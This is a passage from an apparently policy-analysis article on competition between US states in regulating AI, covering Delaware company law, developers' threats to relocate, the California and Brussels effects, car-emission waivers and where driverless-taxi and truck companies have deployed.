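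Many states have passed laws that forbid their own agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, linked the spread of these laws to economic competition between states. If Congress passed minimum safety rules for AI, such as the SAFE AI Act, some state legislatures might likewise decide in advance not to exceed them.

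### Company law, where moving is cheap

In company law, American firms can switch from one state's rules to another's almost for free. A company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders wherever it does business. Switching requires filings and usually a shareholder vote, but no employee has to move. Delaware has long attracted the most large companies, including well over half of the Fortune 500, and collects more than $1 billion a year from company taxes and fees.

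In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of earning this money by letting managers take advantage of shareholders. He argued that other states had copied Delaware to keep their own companies, in a "race for the bottom", and he called for federal minimum standards. Ralph Winter, a Yale law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company whose legal home let managers cheat them. Such a company would struggle to raise money and be easier to take over, so he argued that managers had good reason to choose laws that investors liked.

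Robert Daines tested the two views in 2001 by comparing the market value of companies with the value of their assets. Between 1981 and 1996, Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere, by about 5% in his best-known estimate, which supports Winter. But companies choose where to incorporate, so Delaware may attract better companies rather than make companies more valuable. In 2004 Guhan Subramanian found that the advantage had disappeared after 1996 and had been confined to small firms, which made up about 2% of his sample by size.

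Delaware has recently faced more competition. In January 2024 one of its judges voided Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and that June Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's legal home to Texas. Dropbox and the advertising company The Trade Desk chose Nevada, where shareholders must generally prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law to hold a director personally liable. In March 2025 Delaware amended its own law. Controlling shareholders can now protect most of their deals with the company from lawsuits by getting approval from either independent directors or the other shareholders. Courts had often required both. The amendment also narrowed the range of internal records that shareholders may inspect.

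Two months later Texas let listed companies stop shareholders who own less than 3% from suing on the company's behalf. The sequence looks like the game at the start of this section, in which a state loosens its rules after firms begin to leave and a rival loosens its own further. Whether shareholders are worse off is still in dispute. Supporters of Delaware's amendment say its courts had gone too far. If they are right, the state was correcting a bad rule.

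The episode shows that a state can respond within about a year when firms can leave cheaply and its budget depends on them. But Winter's reassurance does not apply to AI safety, because it relies on investors, who can punish bad company law by withholding money the company needs. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi was never its customer, and a patient misled by a free chatbot cannot lower the provider's share price. Reincorporating also does not free a company from rules on how its AI agents treat people.

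### Would AI developers leave?

AI companies have often warned that regulation will push them to move elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) collects many of these warnings to rebut them. OpenAI told the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive development to places with minimal oversight. It told a British consultation on copyright that companies choose where to train models based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure costs and ease of compliance. In a survey by the British technology group Tech Nation, 43% of founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad.

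Such statements are weak evidence, because a company can gain from a threat it does not mean. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Firms do carry out some threats, as Uber did when it moved its test cars from San Francisco to Arizona, but few software companies would give up their users in California to avoid the state's rules.

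Konisky's paper on state susceptibility, drawing on work by Kathryn Harrison, describes how a government might judge a firm's threat to leave. The government should ask whether the firm could really move, how much its departure would hurt, and how much support the government would lose among voters by giving in. An AI developer isn't tied to a mine or harbour, but it depends on scarce engineers, many of whom live around San Francisco. Its departure would hurt California's budget, so state officials have reason to take even a doubtful threat seriously.

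Abiri's main reply is that good rules cost firms little and can even help them. Firms in the British financial regulator's sandbox, where they test new products under supervision, raised 15% more money. Moving to China would not let a firm escape regulation, because China requires security assessments before companies release AI models to the public, and one such assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Abiri also cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mostly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

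Some of this evidence is less convincing than the rest. The British regulator chose which firms entered its sandbox, so those firms may have been more promising from the start. Abiri cites a survey of investors as early evidence on AI rules, but the survey was about digital assets. Abiri also calls environmental regulation perhaps the strongest evidence that rules encourage innovation, while Greenstone concluded that his results undermine the idea that such rules cost regulated firms nothing. Both could be right, since California's rules may have helped electric-car makers while air rules slowed polluting factories.

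Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. California's and New York's frontier AI laws avoid putting a disproportionate burden on small firms because they apply mainly to the largest developers.

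The article is also about countries, and moving from California to Texas is much easier than moving from Britain to the United States because no one needs a visa. Evidence that rules rarely drive firms abroad may therefore understate how readily firms would move between states. But moving within the country also does less to help a firm avoid rules. New York's filing requirement, for example, applies to a large developer that deploys a frontier model in the state, whether its offices are in Manhattan or Austin.

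California had this debate in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI warned that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, answered that it covered any company doing business in California, so leaving would not exempt them. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure.

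New York and Colorado also weakened their AI laws after companies objected. None of these three cases is clearly a race to the bottom, because lobbying can weaken a bill even when no other state is competing for the firms. Another state's influence is easier to see in New York, where most of the final text came from California. But California already regulated frontier developers, and neither state's rules became as weak as those of Texas, which has no specific requirements for frontier developers.

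## When does one strict market set the rule everywhere?

One strict market sets the rule everywhere when companies need its customers and a second, laxer version of the product would cost them more than selling everyone the strict one. Some AI rules meet both conditions, mainly those on how developers test their models and publish safety plans. Rules on notices to users and on licensed work such as therapy usually don't, because a company can follow them only in the states that have them.

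A company that wants customers in California has to follow the state's product rules wherever its offices are, so it can only choose what to sell to customers elsewhere.

### The California and Brussels effects

The political scientist David Vogel (1995) named the California effect in *Trading up*. California set strict emission standards for cars, and other states tightened theirs to match. The law professor Anu Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the European Union has the same effect on rules in the rest of the world. She expanded the argument into a book in 2020.

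Bradford distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies follow the strict rule even where no law requires it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments enact the rule themselves. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that has already paid to comply has a reason to ask its own government to impose the same cost on its domestic rivals. But people in a lax state can get products that meet the strict rule even if their legislature does nothing.

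In Bradford (2014), *Exporting Standards*, and in the later book, the effect depends on five conditions:

1. **Market size.** The strict jurisdiction has so many customers that companies will not give them up.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** Its officials have the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish firms that break them.
3. **Strict standards.** Its rules are stricter than other places' rules, at least on some points.
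4. **Targets that cannot leave.** The rules apply to something that stays put, such as sales to consumers, and not to something mobile, such as capital.
5. **Products that are costly to split.** Companies lose more by keeping different versions for different places than they gain from the laxer rules.

A strict market's influence on a firm depends on how large that market is relative to the firm's other sales. An EU directive on scrapping old cars barely affected American carmakers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but it changed what Korean and Japanese carmakers did. California has about one in nine Americans, so a firm that left the state would give up many customers but could still sell to the other eight in nine.

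Colorado's new AI law shows why capacity matters, since few companies would redesign a national product because of a law with a single part-time enforcer. The fourth condition explains why Delaware cannot impose strict company law on the country. Companies can easily leave, whereas consumers rarely move to get a laxer product. Users of software agents are a partial exception because they can switch to a small foreign site that may ignore American state law.

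The fifth condition explains the most about why some rules spread and others don't. Sometimes the law makes it impossible to treat markets differently. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which American authorities had cleared, and the deal collapsed worldwide because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the obstacle is technical, as when Google had trouble isolating its European data and changed its practices worldwide. Scale can also favor a single standard, as when Dow Chemical chose to make all its products meet the EU's chemical rules, wherever it sold them. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, adds that reputation matters, since some firms do not want to tell customers that Europeans get better protection. Minimum wages are easy to split, since a firm can pay one wage in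 France and another in Vietnam.

Bradford predicts that when all the conditions hold, "the more stringent regulator prevails". *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) treats the spread of a rule as a matter of degree, and the partial spread of Europe's privacy law supports this view. The paper cites a 2019 count in which 58% of popular websites let American users both erase their data and take it elsewhere.

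### The price of a second version

The firm's choice comes down to a comparison of costs. Let *F* be the yearly cost of building and running a separate version for the lax states, *n* the number of users there, and *c* the yearly cost of compliance for each of them. The firm follows the strict rule everywhere when:

*F* > *n* × *c*

Suppose a chatbot company has 30 million users in lax states, and giving them the strict version costs $1 each per year, or $30 million. If a separate version for them costs $50 million a year, the company saves $20 million a year by following the strict rule everywhere. But if it can detect each user's location and switch off the strict features outside the strict state for $5 million a year, that costs $25 million less than following the strict rule everywhere, and users in lax states don't get the strict features. The fixed cost of designing the strict version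 does not affect this choice, because the company pays it either way.

Siegmann and Anderljung's fuller version also counts sales, because customers in lax states may dislike the strict product or prefer it. If *r* is the profit the firm loses on each of those users (negative if it gains), the condition becomes *F* > *n* × (*c* + *r*). Suppose the strict chatbot ends emotional conversations early and so earns $2 less per user. Extending it then costs $90 million, so the company pays $50 million for a separate version. If users trust the strict chatbot more and each brings in an extra 50 cents, extending it costs $15 million, so the company offers it everywhere.

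When one state copies a strict rule, it can change what people get in states that do not. Extending the rule to 60 million users in lax states would cost the company $60 million, so it builds a separate version for $50 million instead. Once states with 20 million of those users copy the rule, extending it to the other 40 million costs only $40 million. The company then drops the separate version and applies the rule to those 40 million people too, although their own legislatures never passed it.

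The company must also decide whether the strict state is worth serving. Suppose the state has 10 million users who bring in $60 million a year, and the strict version costs $40 million a year to design and another $10 million to supply to them. If a $5 million switch can confine that version to the state, the company spends $55 million and stays. Without the switch, its cheapest option is to extend the rule to everyone for another $30 million. That brings the total to $80 million, so the company leaves. A rule that is easy to confine to one state therefore doesn't help people elsewhere, but it makes the state less likely to lose the product. Illinois lost at least one therapy app after its ban.

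### Sixty years of car emissions

California's emission standards spread more through law than through carmakers' choices. California began statewide work on vehicle pollution in 1957, and Congress first regulated car emissions in 1965. In 1967, Congress barred states from setting their own standards so that manufacturers wouldn't face many different state rules, but it let California ask for a waiver. In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), Judge Beryl Howell quotes Senator George Murphy telling Congress that "our State will act as a testing agent" for pollution controls.

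The EPA must grant California a waiver unless it finds one of three things: California was arbitrary in judging that its standards protect health at least as well as the federal ones, the state does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or the standards conflict with another part of the statute. It has granted more than 100 waivers and refused one outright only once. In 1977 Congress let other states adopt standards identical to California's, and by May 2025 seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of them. California estimates that the states using its standards account for 39.7% of new light-vehicle registrations. Because those states had to copy California exactly, carmakers have faced at most two standards.

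Carmakers did not all build one car for the whole country. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) reports that Honda certified at least some models to both state and federal standards, because it feared sending the wrong cars to the wrong states. General Motors instead employed full-time staff to ensure that the mix of cars it sold in each state met that state's required average. Dealers in Maine sold cleaner cars than the state required, probably because the surrounding states required them and shipping one mix to the whole region was cheaper. The council could not tell how much a second version cost, because manufacturers would not disclose the figures. Bradford herself lists car emissions among the cases where firms split their products.

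The evidence that other governments copied California is stronger. Howell notes that the first federal emission standards came largely from California, and that in 1988 the state required devices that detect faults in a car's emission controls, two years before Congress did. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to strict countries tended to have stricter standards at home.

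California's influence does not extend to pollution rules in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, used state data on the cost of pollution control from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". That fits Bradford's conditions. A carmaker must meet California's exhaust limits to sell cars there, but an Ohio factory can sell its goods there without meeting the state's limits on factory smoke.

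Every step of this history depended on permission from Congress, and in 2025 Congress withdrew some of it. That February the EPA relabelled three waivers as federal "rules" and sent them to Congress. One let California end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, and the other two covered heavy trucks. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a new rule with a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes, and it stops the agency from issuing a similar rule later. Congress cancelled all three waivers, and President Trump signed the repeals on 12 June 2025.

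California and ten other states sued the same day. They note in their complaint that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the act did not apply to these waivers. According to Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*, an appeals court ruled in July 2026 on which trade groups could join the case, but no court has decided whether the repeals were lawful. The states may well lose. At a February hearing, the trial judge said some of their claims faced "a significant challenge" from an earlier appeals ruling, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*.

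In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009. Judge Howell blocked this with a preliminary injunction on 2 September. She reasoned that the EPA had written in the waivers that they were not rules, so it could not treat them as rules only when dealing with Congress. The administration appealed within two weeks, and in November senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn her decision. *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote by then. The three repeals of 2025 remain in force. The four older waivers survive for now, and the Democratic majorities that take over in January are unlikely to repeal them.

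California's AI laws need no federal waiver, because Congress has never barred states from regulating AI. Opponents therefore can't cancel a waiver by simple majority and would have to pass an ordinary bill. But no federal statute protects California's role in AI either. The FRONTIER Act's ceiling makes no exception for California, so developers would have no stricter state rule on catastrophic risk to extend to everyone. The SAFE AI Act sets a floor, so it would still allow such a rule.

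The emissions waiver was meant to limit the damage from a mistake as well as to clean the air. The National Research Council points out that if a strict standard forces manufacturers to use a technology that fails, there are fewer defective cars to recall when only one state has tried it. A de facto effect removes that safeguard, because any faults in the strict version reach all of a company's customers. It also makes comparison impossible, because if every chatbot user in the country has California's safeguards, there is no group without them to measure against.

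### A forecast for AI, and what companies did

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared and two years before the EU's AI Act became law. They worked from the Commission's draft and expected companies to extend only some of its duties beyond Europe. Their forecast for each duty depended mainly on whether it required "early forking", their term for changing a system early in its development. A company that had to make such a change for Europe would need to maintain two systems in parallel to offer anything different elsewhere.

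*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* rated a worldwide effect as likely for medical devices, plausible for software that hires and manages workers, and likely for some general-purpose models if complying changed how they were trained. It predicted little effect from outright bans, or from rules on software that firms already sell country by country, such as credit scoring. Disclosure rules fell in between. A company can add a notice to a chatbot for Europeans alone, but might show it to everyone if customers came to see it as a mark of quality.

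The forecast about general-purpose models has held up fairly well. The AI Act's duties on their developers began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting them, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers how a company assesses and manages the risks of its most capable models, and companies sell largely the same models in Ohio as in France. California's SB 53 has a similar effect. Anthropic published its framework under that law in December 2025, shortly before the law required it, and anyone in the world can read it.

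The laws are only part of the reason these companies publish safety frameworks, because Anthropic and OpenAI had done so voluntarily in 2023 and Google had followed in 2024. The main effect of SB 53 and the AI Act is that the companies can no longer quietly stop.

Other companies kept products out of Europe. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and its licence for Llama 4, a family of free-to-download models, did not grant rights to people and companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use products that others built with the models. Meta earns little directly from free downloads, so it gave up less revenue by excluding Europe than a company with paying subscribers would.

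Companies with more to lose mostly delayed. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024, blaming a competition law, and released them there in spring 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user, but left out the European Economic Area and Switzerland until later. OpenAI did not blame a particular rule for the delay, so its case is weak evidence about regulation. Both cases fit Bradford's first condition, since neither company stayed out of a market that large for long.

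There is little evidence yet on whether the forecast for hiring software and medical devices is right. The EU's duties for these products were due to start in August 2026 at the earliest, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by more than a year.

### Which AI rules spread

Complying with a rule only where it applies is often cheaper for an AI developer than for a carmaker. The developer can change how a chatbot answers in one state by adding a written instruction that the model reads before each conversation, or by filtering the output, without retraining the model. Complying only locally is expensive mainly when a rule affects the model itself or the company as a whole.

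| Rule | What confining it to one state would take | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | A separate, untested model for other states | Everywhere |
| Publishing a safety plan | Nothing would work, since anyone can read it | Everywhere |
| Documents for business customers | Withholding papers the developer has already written | Mostly everywhere |
| Telling users that they are talking to a machine | A message shown by location | Mostly local |
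| Explaining a rejection to a job applicant | Applying it only to jobs in that state | Local |
| Bans on therapy chatbots | A block by location | Local |

Testing is the clearest case of one strict market setting the rule everywhere. Once a developer has tested whether a model can help build a weapon, the result applies to every user, so extending the rule adds no cost per user. Incident reporting is a more mixed case. New York's shorter deadline does not require a developer to report to California any sooner, but a developer that fixes the fault behind an incident will probably fix it for everyone.

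Colorado's hiring law contains both kinds of rules. A developer that describes its software's data and flaws for an employer in Denver can send the same document to an employer in Houston at almost no extra cost. But each employer decides whether to explain rejections, and one in Houston gains little by offering explanations that Texas does not require. Applicants there may still benefit indirectly if the employer reads about a flaw and stops relying on the software.

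A notice costs almost nothing to display, so a company's decision to show it everywhere depends mainly on whether it puts users off. Suppose a reminder that a companion chatbot is not human costs the company 10 cents a year in lost use from each of 30 million people in states that don't require it. Showing it to all of them would cost $3 million a year, far more than building a message that appears only in certain states. A company whose shopping assistant has customers who don't mind the notice would lose nothing, and might show it to everyone to keep its software simple.

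Bans almost never spread from one market to others, because a company that applied a ban everywhere would give up all its income from that use where it is still legal. For therapy chatbots to be banned in thirty states, legislators or regulators in each of those states would have to act.

Driverless taxis are subject to both kinds of rule. If a state forces a company to change how its cars react to pedestrians, the company will usually make the same change elsewhere. In 2023, General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, stopped its driverless cars nationwide days after California suspended its permits. But a company has no reason to apply San Francisco's limits on operating hours or pick-up points in Phoenix.

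## Where have driverless-car companies gone, and did the rules decide it?

Driverless-taxi companies have gone to big, mostly warm cities, and state law has largely decided which of those cities they could open in. By the end of September 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was offering driverless rides to the public in fifteen American cities, all in states whose law allows it. But most states that allow driverless taxis don't have any. Three of the fifteen cities are in California, which has some of the strictest permit rules in the country.

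### What four states require

In California a company deals with two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for the cars in three stages:

1. **Testing with a driver.** A trained employee sits at the wheel, ready to take over. The company must report every collision, and once a year it must report how often the employee or the software ended automated driving.
2. **Driverless testing.** The company must first test the car in controlled conditions like those it will meet on the road. It must keep a two-way link to a remote operator and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the car.
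3. **Deployment.** The company may offer the cars to the public, within the area, road types and weather that the DMV has approved.

The Public Utilities Commission then decides who may carry passengers. Its pilot permits allow only free rides, while its deployment permits allow fares. To charge for driverless rides, a company needs deployment permits from both agencies. Waymo got its driverless-testing permit in October 2018 but could not charge for driverless rides until August 2023. San Francisco officials objected to the 2023 decision but had no power to block it.

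Arizona requires much less. A 2018 order by Governor Doug Ducey, which legislators later wrote into statute, requires a company to certify that its car can obey traffic law and stop itself safely if the system fails. The company then registers and insures the car much like any other. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, almost three years before it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco.

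Texas began with light rules for driverless cars and has since tightened them. A 2017 law allowed driverless cars that were insured, registered and able to obey traffic law, and barred cities from regulating them. In 2025 the legislature required companies that run driverless vehicles commercially to get state authorisation. They must give emergency services a plan and certify that their vehicles meet the state's conditions, and the Texas DMV can suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public. The requirement came after driverless services had arrived, which is the opposite of what a race to the bottom predicts.

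New York allows companies only to test self-driving cars, and only with a licensed driver in the car. The state offers no further permit, so even a company with a perfect record in New York cannot open a driverless service there.

### The map in July 2026

The table below uses the July classification of states from *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a table of state laws kept by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The insurance figures also draw on *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (Smith, 2026), a report for Connecticut's legislature.

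| State law | States | Minimum liability cover |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment (26) | Alabama, Arizona, Arkansas, California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana (commercial vehicles only), Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, New Hampshire, New Mexico, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, West Virginia | From ordinary car insurance, as in Texas, to $5 million, as in California |
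| Testing only (8 and Washington, D.C.) | Hawaii, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York, Ohio, Vermont, Washington | Ordinary car insurance in Hawaii and Ohio; a $10 million umbrella policy, among others, in Massachusetts; $5 million elsewhere |
| No specific law (14) | Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware, Idaho, Illinois, Indiana, Minnesota, Missouri, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, Wisconsin, Wyoming | Usually none; $5 million for testing in Connecticut |
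| Mixed (2) | Michigan, Virginia | Ordinary car insurance in Michigan; none stated in Virginia |

Michigan allows testing of any automated vehicle, but deployment only in on-demand ride networks. Virginia allows only a pilot of driverless trucks that carry crash cushions at roadworks. States also attach different conditions to deployment. Kansas generally requires a licensed driver in the car for the first twelve months and Arkansas for the first six.

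In states with no driverless-car law, ordinary traffic law still applies, and what it permits depends on how officials read rules written for human drivers. According to Smith, Wisconsin's transport department says a driver must be in physical control at all times, which amounts to a ban. Wyoming allows testing and asks companies to report it voluntarily. Illinois and Minnesota permit testing under governors' orders, and Oregon has a voluntary notification form, although IIHS lists all three as having no law. Uber was carrying passengers in self-driving test cars in Pittsburgh in 2016, when Pennsylvania had no statute on them. Few companies would put hundreds of driverless cars on the road on that basis, because a new governor or attorney general could read the same traffic code differently.

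Insurance minimums vary even more than permits. Smith found that nineteen states require only what they require of ordinary cars, and that no state requires more than $10 million. Suppose a driverless car injures a cyclist, who loses $900,000 in medical bills and wages. California's minimum would cover all of it, but Texas's would cover only $30,000, and she would have to collect the rest from the company. Alphabet could easily pay, but a start-up with a few leased cars might go bankrupt first. California's requirement therefore protects people most from the smallest companies. It has not kept out Waymo, which operates in both states.

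### Where cars and trucks run without a driver

Ten states have vehicles that run without a driver, at least some of the time. The population figures are for whole metropolitan areas, though the services cover only parts of them.

| State | State rule | Minimum cover | Metropolitan areas (millions of people) | Winter | Who runs there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Deployment, in stages | $5 million | Los Angeles 13, San Francisco 5, San Diego 3 | Mild | Waymo; Zoox in San Francisco |
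| Texas | Deployment, one authorisation | $30,000 per person hurt | Dallas 8, Houston 8, San Antonio 3, Austin 3 | Mild, occasional ice | Waymo; Tesla; trucks |
| Florida | Deployment | $1 million | Miami 6, Tampa 3, Orlando 3 | Warm | Waymo; Tesla in Tampa and Orlando |
| Arizona | Deployment, self-certified | $25,000 per person hurt | Phoenix 5 | Dry and mild | Waymo; trucks |
| Georgia | Deployment | $100,000 per person hurt | Atlanta 6 | Mild | Waymo |
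| Colorado | Deployment | $25,000 per person hurt | Denver 3 | Snowy | Waymo |
| Nevada | Deployment | $1.5 million | Las Vegas 2 | Dry and mild | Waymo; Zoox |
| Tennessee | Deployment | $25,000 per person hurt | Nashville 2 | Some snow | Waymo |
| Michigan | Mixed | $250,000 per person hurt | Detroit 4 | Snowy | Waymo, testing only |
| Arkansas | Deployment, after approval | $750,000 | No driverless taxis | Mild | Trucks |

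Waymo is far ahead of the others. Quartz (2026) listed eleven cities that Waymo served in July. It added Denver, San Diego and Tampa around the start of September (Electrek, *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*) and Las Vegas later that month (KSL, *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*). By September it had more than 4,000 cars and gave over 500,000 rides a week (MATR, 2026, *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, San Diego, Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

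Electrek describes Tesla's fleet as a couple of dozen cars that staff monitor remotely. Zoox, which Amazon owns, began free public rides in Las Vegas and then San Francisco in 2025, and by September 2026 it was starting supervised tests in Houston and San Diego. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company also depends on exemptions from federal standards written for cars that have them.

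Automated trucks are hauling freight in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas, according to Buckley and colleagues, although some still have a person on board. Aurora, a leading automated-trucking company, began driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025.

### Do lenient rules predict deployment?

Permission to deploy is a very good predictor of where Waymo operates, but only among big cities. By the Census Bureau's 2024 estimates, 35 metropolitan areas have more than two million people.

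| Metropolitan areas of more than two million | Number | With public Waymo service |
|---|---|---|
| Main city in a state that allows driverless taxis | 20 | 15 |
| Main city in a state that does not, or where the law is mixed or silent | 15 | 0 |

The five gaps in the first row are Philadelphia, Riverside, Charlotte, Sacramento and Pittsburgh. Waymo serves no smaller metropolitan area except San Jose, which has just under two million people and is part of its San Francisco Bay Area service.

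Lenient rules alone do not attract driverless-taxi companies. Of the 25 states that allow driverless taxis (excluding Louisiana, whose law covers only commercial vehicles), 17 have no Waymo service. Mississippi requires no licensed driver and only ordinary car insurance, but its largest metropolitan area, Jackson, has only about 600,000 people. New Hampshire allows deployment, while neighboring Massachusetts allows only testing. Still, no driverless-taxi company has set up in New Hampshire, because a taxi in Nashua cannot collect fares in Boston.

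Weather complicates the comparison. Most of the fifteen large areas where the law is an obstacle have snowy winters, and the rest, such as Seattle and Portland, have wet ones. Almost all the cities that Waymo serves are warm or dry, and it only started service in Denver, its first city with long snowy winters, in September. Waymo might therefore have avoided the northern cities for now even if every state had copied Arizona's law.

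Waymo's plans are the best evidence that law has an effect of its own. In August 2026 its map of current and planned locations showed 30 American cities. Fifteen are now open, and four more are in states that allow driverless taxis. The other eleven include New York, Boston, Chicago, Minneapolis and Portland. In these places the law is mixed, doesn't address driverless taxis or allows only testing, except in New Orleans, where it covers only commercial vehicles. Waymo wants to operate in these cities despite their winters and is preparing to do so before the law has changed.

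Buckley and colleagues named eight cities where operators had announced plans to open in 2026. Seven now have a Waymo service. The exception is Detroit, the only one of the eight in a state with mixed law. Waymo began testing there without drivers in October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). Philadelphia and New York would make a cleaner test of the rules' effect, because only Pennsylvania allows deployment and the cities are less than a hundred miles apart. Their winters are similar, so weather would not explain Philadelphia getting driverless taxis years before New York.

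California's strict permits have delayed driverless taxi services more than they have kept them out. Waymo serves three of the state's five large metropolitan areas, including Los Angeles, the largest of the twenty where the law allows driverless taxis. California also has mild winters, and Waymo and Zoox have their headquarters there, so their engineers could test close to the office. Because the state decides for every city, one approval can cover a large area. In August 2026 Waymo won permission to operate across 18 counties, according to Electrek. A company can plan around a long list of requirements if it knows that meeting them will let it open a service, but New York offers no such prospect.

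Strict permits also affect companies differently. Tesla started carrying paying passengers in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. In the San Francisco Bay Area that summer, it had an employee at the wheel because it held only California's permit for testing with a driver. Its next cities for rides without a driver included Tampa and Orlando. With the same technology, Tesla thus went without drivers first where it needed no staged permits. Tesla's location alone is not enough to tell whether California's permits worked as intended by keeping out a car that was not ready, or only kept out a company that did not want to file the reports.

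Companies' choices of where to run driverless trucks have tracked the rules more closely than their choices for driverless taxis. California should attract driverless trucks because it has mild weather and the country's busiest container ports, but for years its permits excluded vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds, and the DMV did not propose to admit heavy trucks until 2025. Truck companies can choose among many freight routes, and they set up their first driverless routes in Texas instead.

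### Uber's sixteen cars

The clearest case of regulatory arbitrage in driverless cars began on 14 December 2016, when Uber started offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee at the wheel. It had not applied for California's testing permit. The state defined autonomous cars as those that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring, and Uber argued that its cars needed monitoring and so were no more autonomous than a Tesla on Autopilot. That same day the DMV disagreed and told Uber to stop. Uber continued for a week, until the DMV revoked the registrations of all sixteen cars.

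The next day Uber loaded the cars onto trucks and sent them to Arizona, where it needed no special permit. Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads" and criticised California for over-regulating. By February 2017 Uber was carrying passengers in Tempe, and Ducey took the first ride.

Uber refused to get a permit that cost $150 and that twenty companies already held. The permit mainly added paperwork, including public reports of crashes and of how often the software or the driver ended automated driving. Arizona did not require companies to publish those figures, so by moving there Uber avoided some public scrutiny as well as the fee.

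Uber moved only sixteen cars to Arizona and kept its headquarters in San Francisco, though the episode is often described as a company fleeing California. In March 2017, less than three months after the cars left, Uber applied for the California permit after all and brought two cars back. Arizona remained a main testing site until one of Uber's cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018.

Uber could easily move to a state with looser rules because it was only testing its cars. It could gather data on traffic in either state, and the tests brought in little money from fares. A company that already earns money from hundreds of thousands of riders in one state would lose most of that income by leaving. Firms are therefore most likely to shop for lenient rules early on, when they have few customers and their software is least proven.

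### What city councils tried in 2026

Minnesota has no law on deploying driverless cars that would override city rules, so Minneapolis could try to write its own. On 1 October 2026 its council approved an ordinance that would have required a person in every autonomous ride-hailing car while it operated. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, Longworth (2026) reported the next day in *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*. On 15 October the council voted 7 to 5 to override the veto, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*, but it needed nine votes.

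Supporters said the rule would protect thousands of ride-hailing jobs. Frey called it a back-door ban on companies like Waymo and said he wanted "thoughtful regulation for safety", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). On MATR's figures, an average Waymo car gives about 18 rides a day. A monitor in the car for 16 hours a day at $20 an hour would cost $320, or about $18 a ride, as much as many short taxi trips. This supports Frey's description, because a company would have little reason to run a driverless service on those terms.

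The sponsors have promised to try again, and one of them, Robin Wonsley, wants rules that put "workers and local government in the driver's seat". Waymo has been testing in the city since last winter with people at the wheel but has not yet taken customers. In the same week, the council in neighbouring St. Paul asked its planning commission to study driverless cars and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and worker protections.

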